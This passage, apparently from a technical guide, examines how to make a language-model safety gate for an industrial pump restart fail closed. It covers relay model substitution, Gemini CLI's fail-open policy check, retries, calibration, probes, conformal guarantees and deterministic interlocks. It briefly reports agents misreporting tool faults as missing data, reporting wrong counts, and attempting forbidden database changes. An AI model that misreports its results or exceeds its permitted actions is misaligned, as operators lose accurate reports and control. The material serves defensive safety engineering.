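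Statistical tests can detect such changes by comparing many replies with those expected from the advertised model. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 services that supplied the advertised model. When a supplier substituted 10% of replies, the test detected this with at least 69% probability in 13 of 16 settings. KBF, which compares a relay with the developer's official service, flagged all 155 economically relevant substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 16 matching services.

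These tests take many requests, so a substitute model may answer some of the pump's requests before an alarm comes. An alarm may also be false. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that changes to the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) or sampling settings can shift replies enough to look like substitution.

The plant can avoid most of this uncertainty by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computer and checking that the file has not changed. If it has to use a remote service, it should buy directly from the developer and request a specific dated version where one is available.

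Sometimes one model openly replaces another. For example, Anthropic suggests retrying a refused request on another Claude model, either in the customer's program or automatically on Anthropic's servers. For the pump's gate, automatic fallback should stay off unless the plant has tested the second model as thoroughly as the first.

### Checks that exist but fall short

Most programs that call language models check the replies. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where the code calls a model and acts on the reply. They compared the checks at each place with an expected contract, meaning the conditions the program needs to enforce before the call, in the prompt and after the reply.

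To build the contracts, one AI agent described what each call was supposed to achieve. Another derived the necessary conditions from that description without seeing the code, and a third listed the conditions the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results, either in full or by sampling.

The code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 26 of the 492 sites with an assessable contract (5.3%) fully met that contract. The median site met a third of its contract. The share that fully met it was only slightly higher, at 5.8%, among sites whose replies could decide what the program did next. The researchers attribute the gap between 82% and 5.3% to programs often checking whether a reply had the right form but not whether its content was acceptable.

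Of the 1,697 gaps found, 146 were fail-open handling, in which the program used a default or passed a failure on as a normal result. These gaps occurred at 128 sites in 30 of the 40 systems. Code that handled errors or retried calls was also more common than code that compared a reply with a list of allowed values (479 instances against 114).

The expected contracts depend on judgment, so other analysts might have written slightly different ones. Most gaps had no security consequence. When the researchers looked for gaps that could lead to harm, they excluded those whose only effect was a failed run or a poorer result. They found that fixing the fail-open handling would have narrowed only one route to an attack and closed none. The percentages do show that a reviewer can't rely on a count of checks, but they don't estimate how often industrial gates fail, because the systems studied are software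 agents, such as coding tools and research assistants, not certified plant systems.

### How Gemini CLI's policy check failed open

Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets a model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, has an optional safety check that works much like the pump's gate. Before carrying out a proposed action, the program asks a model whether the action complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user.

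Weng and colleagues found six points at which the program could return a decision, and five of them allowed the action. The program returned ALLOW if the reply was empty or could not be parsed, or if the request failed. It could deny an action only if it received a reply that it could parse.

Two later guards should have caught these failures. Both were written to fail closed, blocking the action if a safety check reported an error. But the policy check never reported one because it turned every failure into an ordinary ALLOW. The guards therefore treated each failure as a normal approval, and a third guard of the same kind would have done the same.

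The same mistake at the pump would be an error handler that returns GRANT when the model's service is down. The motor starter would then receive a permission with a valid safety code and sequence number. To prevent this, the program can set its result to WITHHOLD before it calls the model and change it in only one place, after every check has passed. Any error then leaves the result at WITHHOLD. A reviewer also has to check only one line, instead of six return points spread through the code.

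Models themselves can also report a technical fault as an absence of data. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), agents did this in 56.6% of 396 valid runs in which their tools returned empty or malformed results. The surrounding program, rather than the model, should therefore search for the pump's permits.

Attaching a warning and leaving the next step to a model is also not enough. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gave agents silently wrong results. Without protection, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the affected runs. A second model with access to extra checks marked the result as suspect in 82.4% of those runs, but when its warning was only advice, 71.2% of the runs still ended with a wrong count.

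### Failing closed or open on purpose

Some designers deliberately choose what happens on an error, and their choices differ. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a filter that stops developers from sending passwords or confidential data to a coding model. Another model reads each prompt and decides whether to allow it, block it or send it for review. If that model takes more than ten seconds, returns an unreadable reply or an unknown decision, or can't be reached, the filter blocks the prompt. Park, Kim and Shim chose this because a leak is irreversible, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

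This rule may cause more false alarms than the test suggests. Of the 927 test replies, 834 were valid JSON, and the program recovered decisions from the other 93 with looser parsing instead of blocking them. If those 93 were spread evenly between safe and sensitive prompts, strict blocking would have raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to about 13%. A plant that plans to use the strict rule should measure its false stops with it switched on.

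In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use gates made of ordinary code, not models, to check an agent's proposed changes to simulated airline bookings. If a gate finds that a change breaks the airline's rules, it rejects the change. If the gate itself crashes, the system is designed to fail open. It records the error and lets the change through, so that bugs in the gates do not cause new false blocks.

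Failing open is easier to defend for the airline bookings than for the pump. The bookings were simulated, and a crashed gate removed only an extra check, since the airline's tools would have accepted the same change without the gates. Failing open also did not prevent false blocks from badly written rules. One gate rejected 42 baggage changes, 40 of them legitimate.

Failing open at the pump is defensible only if the existing interlock is adequate on its own. The same condition applies when the model is unavailable. Crashes may also happen at bad moments, because unusual data often causes them. For example, the code might crash on a permit with an empty equipment field, and that permit could be the one for the removed relief valve.

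Other programs have defaults that suit their purpose but would be dangerous in a gate. *QuickScope* (2026) searches for questions that are hard for models. It scores time-outs and unreadable replies as correct to avoid counting a formatting problem as a hard question. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) studies groups of models that repeatedly revise their estimates. If a model keeps failing to reply, the software reuses the model's previous estimate. With the same default, the pump's gate would reuse yesterday's GRANT if the model kept failing to reply.

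Staff can more easily accept a gate that fails closed if they can see why it refused. The robot gate that Chepuri and Srivastava propose returns a reason code with each rejection. A pump operator who sees "permit register did not reply" knows to have the register repaired, but one who sees only a refusal may just press the button again.

### Deadlines and late replies

A time-out works only if its deadline suits the task. In the PolicyGuard test, half the replies arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so a ten-second limit would rarely cut off a working model. QuickScope allows 120 seconds because no hazardous process depends on a quick answer. For the pump, the deadline should depend on how long the plant readings in the prompt stay valid. A model too slow to meet that deadline should be replaced rather than given more time.

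The deadline also has to cover the whole reply. Some timers restart whenever a new piece of text arrives, so a slow stream can continue for minutes without triggering them.

Suppose the first call misses its deadline and the program tries again. Meanwhile, a fitter has removed the relief valve, so the second reply is WITHHOLD. Then the first reply arrives, and it is GRANT. If both calls used the same random code, the late GRANT would pass the format check. The program should therefore create a new code for every attempt and cancel it when that attempt's deadline passes.

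It should also read the plant's state again for each attempt, because three attempts of ten seconds each can take half a minute.

### What retries do to the error rate

Retrying replaces a useless reply with a usable one, but it can also make a wrong permission more likely. Suppose the model responds to an unsafe request with WITHHOLD 90% of the time, a malformed reply 9% of the time and GRANT 1% of the time. The malformed share is plausible because 9% of GPT-5-mini's replies to one type of puzzle in the QuickScope tests were unreadable. The table shows the effect of four rules, assuming that repeated calls are independent and that the plant has its usual 200 unsafe requests a year.

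| Rule | Chance of a wrong permission | Wrong permissions a year |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed reply means WITHHOLD | 1% | 2 |
| Retry until the reply is valid | 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 1.1% | 2.2 |
| Make three calls and accept any GRANT | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% | 5.9 |
| A malformed reply means GRANT | 1% + 9% = 10% | 20 |

Every row uses the same model, but treating malformed replies as approvals is by far the worst rule. Retrying until the reply is valid adds little risk on these figures, because the malformed 9% then split between WITHHOLD and GRANT in the same 90-to-1 ratio as the valid replies.

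Allowing only one retry adds slightly less risk and still avoids many false stops. If 9% of replies to the 9,800 safe requests are also malformed, and the model grants a safe request 88% of the time, one retry turns about 776 false stops a year into permissions. It adds 0.18 wrong permissions a year, or about one every five and a half years.

Those averages don't show what happens on the requests that confuse the model most. With the illegible shift log described earlier, the model without a grammar replied GRANT 3% of the time, gave another valid verdict 7% of the time and otherwise produced unusable text. Withholding permission after the first unusable reply keeps the chance of a wrong permission at 3%. One retry raises it to 5.7%, and retrying until the reply is valid raises it to 30%, the same as with a grammar that includes DEFER. The unusable text was a sign that something was wrong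 with the log, and repeated retries discard that sign.

The program should therefore retry at most once, and only after a fault that a new call might fix, such as an overloaded server or a missing end marker. It should send refusals and contradictory verdicts to a person. Retries also help less than they would if calls failed independently, because failures tend to cluster. In the study of model panels, the share of cases in which the software had to reuse old estimates averaged at most 3.18% under any one set of conditions, but it was 37.87% in one trial.

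The surrounding program, rather than the model, has to count the attempts. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, 66 of 480 runs hit the limit on repeated steps, and Llama models tended to keep retrying after receiving an unfamiliar error code.

An operator who resubmits a refused request can produce the same effect as a program that accepts any GRANT in three calls, which few designers would choose. If the calls are independent, an unsafe request has a 3% chance of passing within three tries and a nearly 10% chance within ten. To prevent this, the program can keep a WITHHOLD in force until one of the deciding facts changes or a supervisor reviews the request. This does not protect against an unsafe request that the model grants every time, because the first call is enough to start the pump.

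## Plausible but wrong replies

A reply can pass every check of form and timing and still contain the wrong verdict. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) documents this in machine diagnosis. The study used NASA's simulated sensor data from jet engines run until failure. A small neural network read every measurement and calculated an anomaly score, a measure of how far the engine's behaviour was from normal. When the estimated risk crossed a threshold, the program called a language model for a diagnosis with a severity rating.

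Wang compared two models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. The program enforced a fixed JSON format and could parse every reply from both. Wang then analysed 1,600 diagnoses from MiniMax-M2.5. In 20 of them, all validly formatted, the model had rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was above 2.0, and Wang called these safety-critical.

The real number may be higher. Wang also counts 99 severity mismatches, apparently by the same definition, but doesn't explain why the two counts differ. All 99 come from the 113 diagnoses that scored below 0.75 on a rubric with four parts worth 0.25 each. A diagnosis with the wrong severity could still score 0.75 by passing the other three parts, so the count may omit some. The real number could also be lower, because the anomaly score is only an estimate of the engine's condition and some of the low ratings may have been right.

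### Why the text of the reply is not enough

A GRANT has the same verdict line, apart from the random code, whether the relief valve is in place or missing, so a check that reads only that line has to accept both replies or reject both.

A check can tell a plausible but wrong reply from a correct one only by using something that differs between them. It can use facts from the plant, the model's internal calculations, further samples of the model's answer, or an assessment by another model or a person.

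Examining the model alone can help only when the prompt contains the fact needed for a correct reply and the model misreads it. If the logs in the prompt don't record that a valve was removed, the model's internal calculations are the same as they would be with the valve in place.

### Claims that a program can verify

The designer can require the model to list, in fixed fields, the permits, readings and log entries that support its verdict. Ordinary software then compares each one with its source.

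| Claim in the reply | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permit 4471 covers the relief valve and is closed | Look up the number, equipment and status in the register | Another permit may be open |
| Suction pressure is 2.1 bar | Compare with the live reading and the allowed range | The sensor may be stuck |
| The log contains "PSV back from recert" | Search the log for these exact words | The valve may be back on site but still on a shelf |
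| The work on the pump is complete | None, without a switch or a signed record | The fitter may have stopped halfway |

A program can confirm that a permit exists, that a value is in range or that a quotation is genuine, but not what a fitter meant by an abbreviation, whether two notes describe the same job, or whether a log with no recent entries means that nobody is working. A reply can also give the wrong verdict even though every claim it lists is true, because it left out the one relevant permit.

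If a claim behind a GRANT fails its check, the program should withhold permission. The same checks can also reveal when the model has withheld permission wrongly. If the model returns WITHHOLD on the grounds that a permit is open, but the register shows that permit as closed, the program can send the request to a person with a note of the discrepancy.

A check can easily verify less than it appears to. Wang's rubric gives credit for at least two numbers in a diagnosis but does not compare them with the sensor readings, so two invented readings would earn credit. Comparing the model's severity rating with the anomaly score is a stronger check because the score comes from outside the language model. Wang proposes escalating a case automatically when the score exceeds 2.0 and the model reports low severity. As worded, this rule would miss a medium rating, although Wang's definition of a safety-critical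 case includes medium ratings.

### What a detector would be worth

When a judgement cannot be checked by looking up the answer, a designer might add a detector that gives each reply a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose the detector flags 60% of the pump model's wrong grants and 5% of its correct ones.

| Grants per year (assumed) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
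| Wrong | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Correct | 475 | 9,031 | 9,506 |

If the gate withholds permission for every flagged grant, wrong permissions fall from 2 to 0.8 a year, but the gate also blocks about 475 more safe requests a year. Only about 1 flag in 400 is a real error. A person reviewing the flags would see more than one a day but a real error only about every ten months, and might well start approving them by habit. If the flags stop the pump without review, the detector is worthwhile only if a wrong start does at least 400 times as much harm as a false stop.

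Catching more errors barely changes how often a flag is right. A detector that caught both wrong grants but still flagged 5% of correct ones would be right about once in 240 flags. Keeping the catch rate at 60% and cutting false flags to 0.5% of correct grants would make it right about once in 41.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong reply a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If the scores of right and wrong replies follow bell curves of equal width, the assumed detector has an AUROC of about 0.91. At the same 5% rate of false flags, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would catch about a third of the errors, and one with an AUROC of 0.7 would catch less than a fifth. Real scores may have a different shape, so these conversions are rough.

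### Token probability

The easiest suspicion score to obtain is the probability that the model gave to its verdict, which some services return with the reply. A gate that uses a grammar should read this probability before masking, because masking would hide warning signs such as the valid verdicts' total probability of 10% on the illegible shift log.

However, the model gives its verdict after its reasoning, so the verdict's probability depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "the relief valve is back", the model may assign GRANT a probability of nearly 100% even if the valve is not back.

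Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested several confidence measures on 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models, using questions from seven science and mathematics datasets. In most model families, the versions trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option, whether it was right or wrong. When almost every answer scores close to 100%, neither setting a threshold nor rescaling the scores can separate the errors, because the scores no longer contain the information needed to identify them.

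Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed the same collapse, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were often calibrated as well as models without reasoning training, or better. Plant operators who want to use token probability should therefore first plot their own model's scores for replies known to be right or wrong.

### Stated confidence

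A program can also ask the model to add a percentage to its verdict, which works with any service. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this on 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of being right on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and stating a 25% probability gives an expected score of 0.1875.

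Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst at 0.367, and nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Stated confidence was less useful in other studies. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), eleven mostly older models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, where a gate most depends on low stated confidence as a warning. On the hardest version of one task, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%.

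Müller and colleagues found no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, and only a slight improvement in some reasoning models. They tested open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the contrast with ConfidenceBench. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters whose stated confidence is near the maximum more than 90% of the time. In Wang's comparison, the small Llama model's stated confidence was higher than MiniMax's (0.81 against 0.69), although its diagnoses scored lower on the rubric. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that extra training reduced overconfident errors without a loss of accuracy.

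Even well-calibrated confidence may not identify errors. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be calibrated by stating its overall accuracy every time. If the pump's model added "99.98% confident" to every GRANT, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on the assumed figures, but the two wrong grants would have the same stated confidence as the 9,506 correct ones.

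Rare hazards also need much finer calibration than common ones. Wang considers a monitor that raises an alarm when its estimated probability of a critical event exceeds a threshold θ. If that estimate is never off by more than ε, and critical events make up a share p of all cases, then

share of critical events missed ≤ min(1, (θ + ε) / p)

At the pump, 2% of requests are unsafe (p = 0.02). If the estimate is off by two percentage points, the bound rises to 100% even when θ is zero. The monitor might still catch most unsafe requests, but its calibration would no longer guarantee that it catches any.

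### Agreement across samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT made this popular in 2023. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sets out the underlying assumption that facts a model has learned stay the same from one sample to the next, while invented content varies.

Müller and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt and used the share that agreed as the confidence score. Of the four methods they tested on full-length answers, only this one was well calibrated, even on hard problems with several steps. The method needs ten model calls per prompt instead of one.

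Suppose the pump's gate calls the model three times and permits a start only if all three replies are GRANT. As with turning sampling off, the benefit depends on where the wrong grants come from. If every unsafe request has an independent 1% chance of a GRANT on each call, wrong permissions fall from two a year to one in 5,000 years (200 × 0.01³). If the errors instead come from two requests a year that the model grants almost every time, wrong permissions stay at two a year. The rule adds false stops in both cases. If a safe request has an independent 97% chance of a GRANT on each call, it gets three in a row only 91% of the time, which adds about 560 false stops a year.

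#### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when the answer is one of three words, but free text can express the same meaning in many ways. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

Here p_c is the share of samples in group c. If the program asks the model ten times about the relief valve, the answers "PSV refitted" and "the relief valve is back on" belong to the same group. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method in *Nature* in 2024 to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

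| Ten samples | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in place | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 9 in place, 1 missing | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 7 in place, 3 missing | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 5 in place, 3 missing, 2 unclear | −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.03 |

At the gate, entropy could be more useful when measured over the reasons than over the verdict. Ten replies of GRANT have a verdict entropy of zero, but if seven state that the valve is in place and three that it is missing, the model has misread something. Another model usually groups the statements by meaning, and it can merge ones that differ or separate ones that agree.

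Small samples can also miss uncertainty. If the model would describe the valve as missing 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten samples will include that reply, and the estimated entropy will then be zero.

#### Errors that repeat every time

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. For example, a model may always read the log entry "PSV back from recert" as "refitted", although the valve has only returned from the test workshop and is still in the store. All ten samples then agree on GRANT.

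Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested how well different detectors separated correct answers from these errors and from errors that varied across samples. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets.

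| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. Its score on repeated errors fell below 0.5, presumably because it ranked correct answers that varied as more likely to be wrong than errors that were always the same. Probes, which read the model's internal calculations, did best on repeated errors, though their accuracy also fell.

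Among Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as model size increased, but repeated errors stayed level or became slightly more common. Checking whether answers agree would therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors in larger models. These models are now old, and the causes of repeated errors are unknown, so newer models may behave differently.

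The good calibration that Müller and colleagues found is compatible with this result. If a model is right on 98% of the questions where all its samples agree, agreement is a well-calibrated signal, and the remaining 2% are all repeated errors. Müller and colleagues list systematic shared errors as a limit of the method. A gate that permits a start only on full agreement filters out most other errors, so most of the remaining wrong grants will be repeated errors.

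### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, it calculates a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer (a stage of the calculation). A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states from replies that somebody has labelled right or wrong. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest form:

p(wrong) = σ(w · u)

Here u is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of learned weights, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A probe needs no extra samples, but the program needs access to the hidden states, which normally requires an open-weight model. Alternatively, a separate "observer" model can read the finished reply, and the probe uses the observer's hidden states.

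Published results on detecting hallucinations are often very good. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, one of the datasets was TruthfulQA, and there is reason to doubt results on it.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that TruthfulQA, HaluEval and two other common test sets put the correct and the wrong answer in the same prompt. A detector can then learn differences in wording instead of signs of error. To measure this, they built a baseline that used only the wording and no information from the model. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

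Tests of 22 detectors included two datasets in which models had answered freely. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, trained probes reached 0.91 and averaged 0.88 over twelve models, while methods that did not need labelled examples were close to guessing. RAGTruth, where the answer has to be faithful to supplied documents, is closer to the task of reading shift logs, and every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it.

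*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports far better results on RAGTruth using probes trained on the hidden states of observer models, with 0.894 for all tasks pooled and 0.859 as an average over task types. It notes that differences in error rate between tasks and models raise the pooled figure, so the average is the better guide. The gap between these results and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's may be partly due to the amount of data, because they used only 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training. Neither paper tested this explanation.

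Probes often fail on data unlike their training examples. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that they performed close to randomly on other datasets, even for similar question-answering tasks. Tan and colleagues' probes performed better when moved between trivia and science. They scored 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors, which by the bell-curve estimate means catching roughly 17% to 31% of errors at a 5% rate of false flags.

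A plant would therefore have to train the probe on its own restart requests. With two wrong grants a year, it would take decades to collect enough real errors. Engineers could write artificial errors, but the probe might learn their wording, as in TruthfulQA. They would also have to retrain the probe whenever they changed the model, since *Grounding Probes* ties each probe to one model, one layer and one numeric precision.

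### Selective prediction and conformal guarantees

All these scores need a threshold τ. In selective prediction, the gate acts on a GRANT only if the reply's suspicion score is at most τ, and otherwise defers. Lowering τ should leave fewer errors among the accepted replies but defers more requests. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the usual ways of choosing a threshold generally give no guarantee about the remaining error rate.

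Conformal methods set the threshold with a guarantee. They use a calibration set, a collection of past requests with known correct answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, give this form:

P(R(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

R(τ) is the error rate among accepted replies, α is the highest error rate the designer will tolerate, and δ is the chance that an unrepresentative calibration set leads to a bad threshold. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, provided the calibration cases and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely in any order, as if drawn at random from one pool.

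For each candidate threshold, the program counts the errors among the accepted calibration cases and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the loosest threshold whose limit is at most α. With n accepted cases and no errors, the limit is

1 − δ^(1/n)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a limit of 1%, the plant needs 299 accepted cases without an error.

#### The wrong average

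A 1% limit would be loose, because it would allow 95 wrong permissions among the pump's 9,508 grants a year, and the assumed model makes only two. Most requests are safe, which keeps the average error rate low. To certify an error rate of 0.02%, roughly what the model already achieves, the plant would need about 15,000 accepted cases without an error, which is more than a year and a half of grants.

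The older form of conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible verdicts instead of one, has the same weakness. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) states the guarantee that the set omits the right answer with a probability of at most α. The gate could defer whenever the set contains both GRANT and WITHHOLD. But with α at 1%, the set could omit the right verdict for 100 requests a year, and all 100 could be among the 200 unsafe ones.

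The designer should instead calibrate on unsafe requests alone and limit the share of them that the gate permits. For a 1% limit, the gate must be tested on 299 unsafe requests and permit none. The plant receives 200 unsafe requests a year, so collecting 299 takes about a year and a half. Even with the assumed detector, which reduces the share permitted from 1% to 0.4%, the gate has only a 30% chance of passing this test.

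Salem and colleagues tested how misleading an average can be by changing the mix of easy and hard questions. The standard method then exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Their own method sets a separate threshold for each group of questions. On one of two question sets, it stayed within the limit in every trial for two of three models, but it answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer of the questions. It leaves out groups with fewer than 30 calibration cases, because even a perfect record on so few cases is weak evidence. At the pump, requests involving a removed relief valve could easily be such a group.

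#### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails whenever new requests differ systematically from the calibration cases. During a maintenance shutdown, for instance, dozens of permits are open at once, contractors write the logs in their own style, and unsafe requests become more common. The guarantee for a threshold calibrated during a quieter period then no longer holds.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's basic error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted replies exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and a method that adjusted the threshold along the way did no better. A monitor that was given the correct answer after every request avoided false assurance by certifying none of the 16. The pump's program rarely gets such feedback, since a start that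 causes no harm doesn't prove that the request was safe. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends its guarantee to some changes in the data, but applying it at a plant would still require knowing how the new requests differ from the old ones.

#### A guarantee needs a good score

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold for a score but does not improve the score, as *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) notes about a system that translates instructions into formal logic. If wrong grants get the same scores as correct ones, the system can meet a strict target only by deferring almost everything.

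Kotte calculates how much any method must defer, however good its score. If the model's error rate is μ and the target α is lower, then

share deferred ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

To reduce the pump's wrong grants of permission from 2 to 0.8 a year, a detector would need to flag at least the 1.2 or so wrong grants that make up the difference. The assumed detector flags about 476 grants a year. Nearly all of these flags occur because it cannot rank the wrong grants above the correct ones, and more calibration data would not change that.

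The calibration set also needs correct labels. Zhao (2026) stresses in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the procedure for judging failures can miss them. Suppose an engineer labels past restart requests using the same logs that the model read. If the logs don't record that a valve was missing, the request is labelled safe and the model's GRANT counts as correct. The plant should therefore label these requests from inspections of the pump.

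## Combining the model with independent checks

Thresholds on a model's own output cannot catch an error that the model makes confidently every time. A separate check, which may be a relay, a program, a second model or a person, can catch such an error if it uses information from another source. Its value depends mostly on how often it fails in the same cases as the model.

### An interlock with the last word

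The strongest arrangement for the pump puts a deterministic interlock in series with the model, so that either can block an action. The interlock reads the relief valve's position switch, the permit register and the key cabinet directly, not through the program that writes the prompt. It runs on its own controller and power supply, and the model cannot change its rules or switch it off. If the prompt program mistakenly looks up pump B instead of pump A, the model may answer correctly for pump B, but the interlock still reads the switch on pump A.

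An interlock is also more reliable than a model on the questions it covers. Taukoor and colleagues tested four models on typed machine commands, and the best solved 13 of 15 pairs. A program that applied the rules directly judged all 15 pairs and all 50 cases correctly. Because the same rules had defined the right answers, this result shows that the inputs were sufficient to determine those answers, but it doesn't show that the rules were safe.

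Independent checks also helped in tests of software agents. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of a GPT-4o-mini agent's failures on simulated airline bookings left the database wrong without any error message. They added four gates, each a few lines of code that compared the proposed change with the database, and the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates intervened in 43 of its 250 runs.

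Nearly all the improvement came from one gate, which blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong. A plant should therefore count false stops separately for each rule, because the overall result can be good even when one rule is usually wrong.

How the program combines the checks also matters. Misra and colleagues use a non-compensatory rule in ADMITBench, under which a proposal that fails any mandatory check is ineligible, however well it does on the others. With a weighted score, a confident GRANT and three normal pressure readings could outweigh a missing relief valve.

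### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers have a general pattern, called runtime assurance, for using a component they cannot verify. One example is the Simplex architecture. As Misra and colleagues describe it, an advanced controller operates only while a trusted decision module can keep the system safe or hand over to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, applies this to controllers whose internals are unavailable, so it suits a language model that runs on a supplier's server.

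The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, as in reactive fail-safety. Suppose a model controls the inlet of a tank that must never be more than 95% full. The level rises by 0.1 percentage points a second, the fallback needs 20 seconds to shut the valve, and the monitor checks every five seconds. Up to 25 seconds can pass between the last check that finds the level below the threshold and full closure. The level can rise by 2.5 points in that time, so the monitor has to take over at 92.5%. If it waited for 95%, it would detect the hazard correctly but too late to keep the tank within its limit.

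This time limit does not apply before a pump restart, where the interlock is the monitor and the fallback is to leave the pump isolated.

Runtime assurance covers only the hazards that somebody has written as rules over measurable facts. The plant wanted a model to catch the rest, such as the hazard described in the log entry "temporary gasket on the discharge, keep below 5 bar until Thursday". If the model overlooks that note, the monitor will not catch the hazard either, because no switch detects a temporary gasket and the pump meets every condition the monitor checks.

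Suppose the interlock blocks 180 of the year's 200 unsafe requests and the other 20 are apparent only from the logs. If the model's 1% error rate applies evenly, the two together allow 0.2 wrong starts a year. But a model is more likely to fail on an obscure log entry than on an open permit listed in its prompt. If both of its wrong grants are among the 20, the interlock prevents neither, and the plant still has two wrong starts a year. Engineers should measure the model's error rate on the requests that the interlock cannot judge, because the interlock blocks the model's wrong grants on the others.

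A plant can extend its interlock to cover a type of problem that the model has found. For example, after the model finds a temporary gasket, the plant can add a field for temporary parts to the permit form and an interlock rule that checks it. The interlock then covers the next temporary gasket if the fitter fills in the field.

### RoboGuard: a model that writes the rules

RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots that follow a language model's plans, is meant to cover hazards that nobody wrote down in detail. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A second model, which has no access to the user's request, uses the robot's current map of places and objects to turn these into specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about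 what may happen and when. An ordinary program then tests the robot's plan against the specific rules and, if the plan breaks one, replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them.

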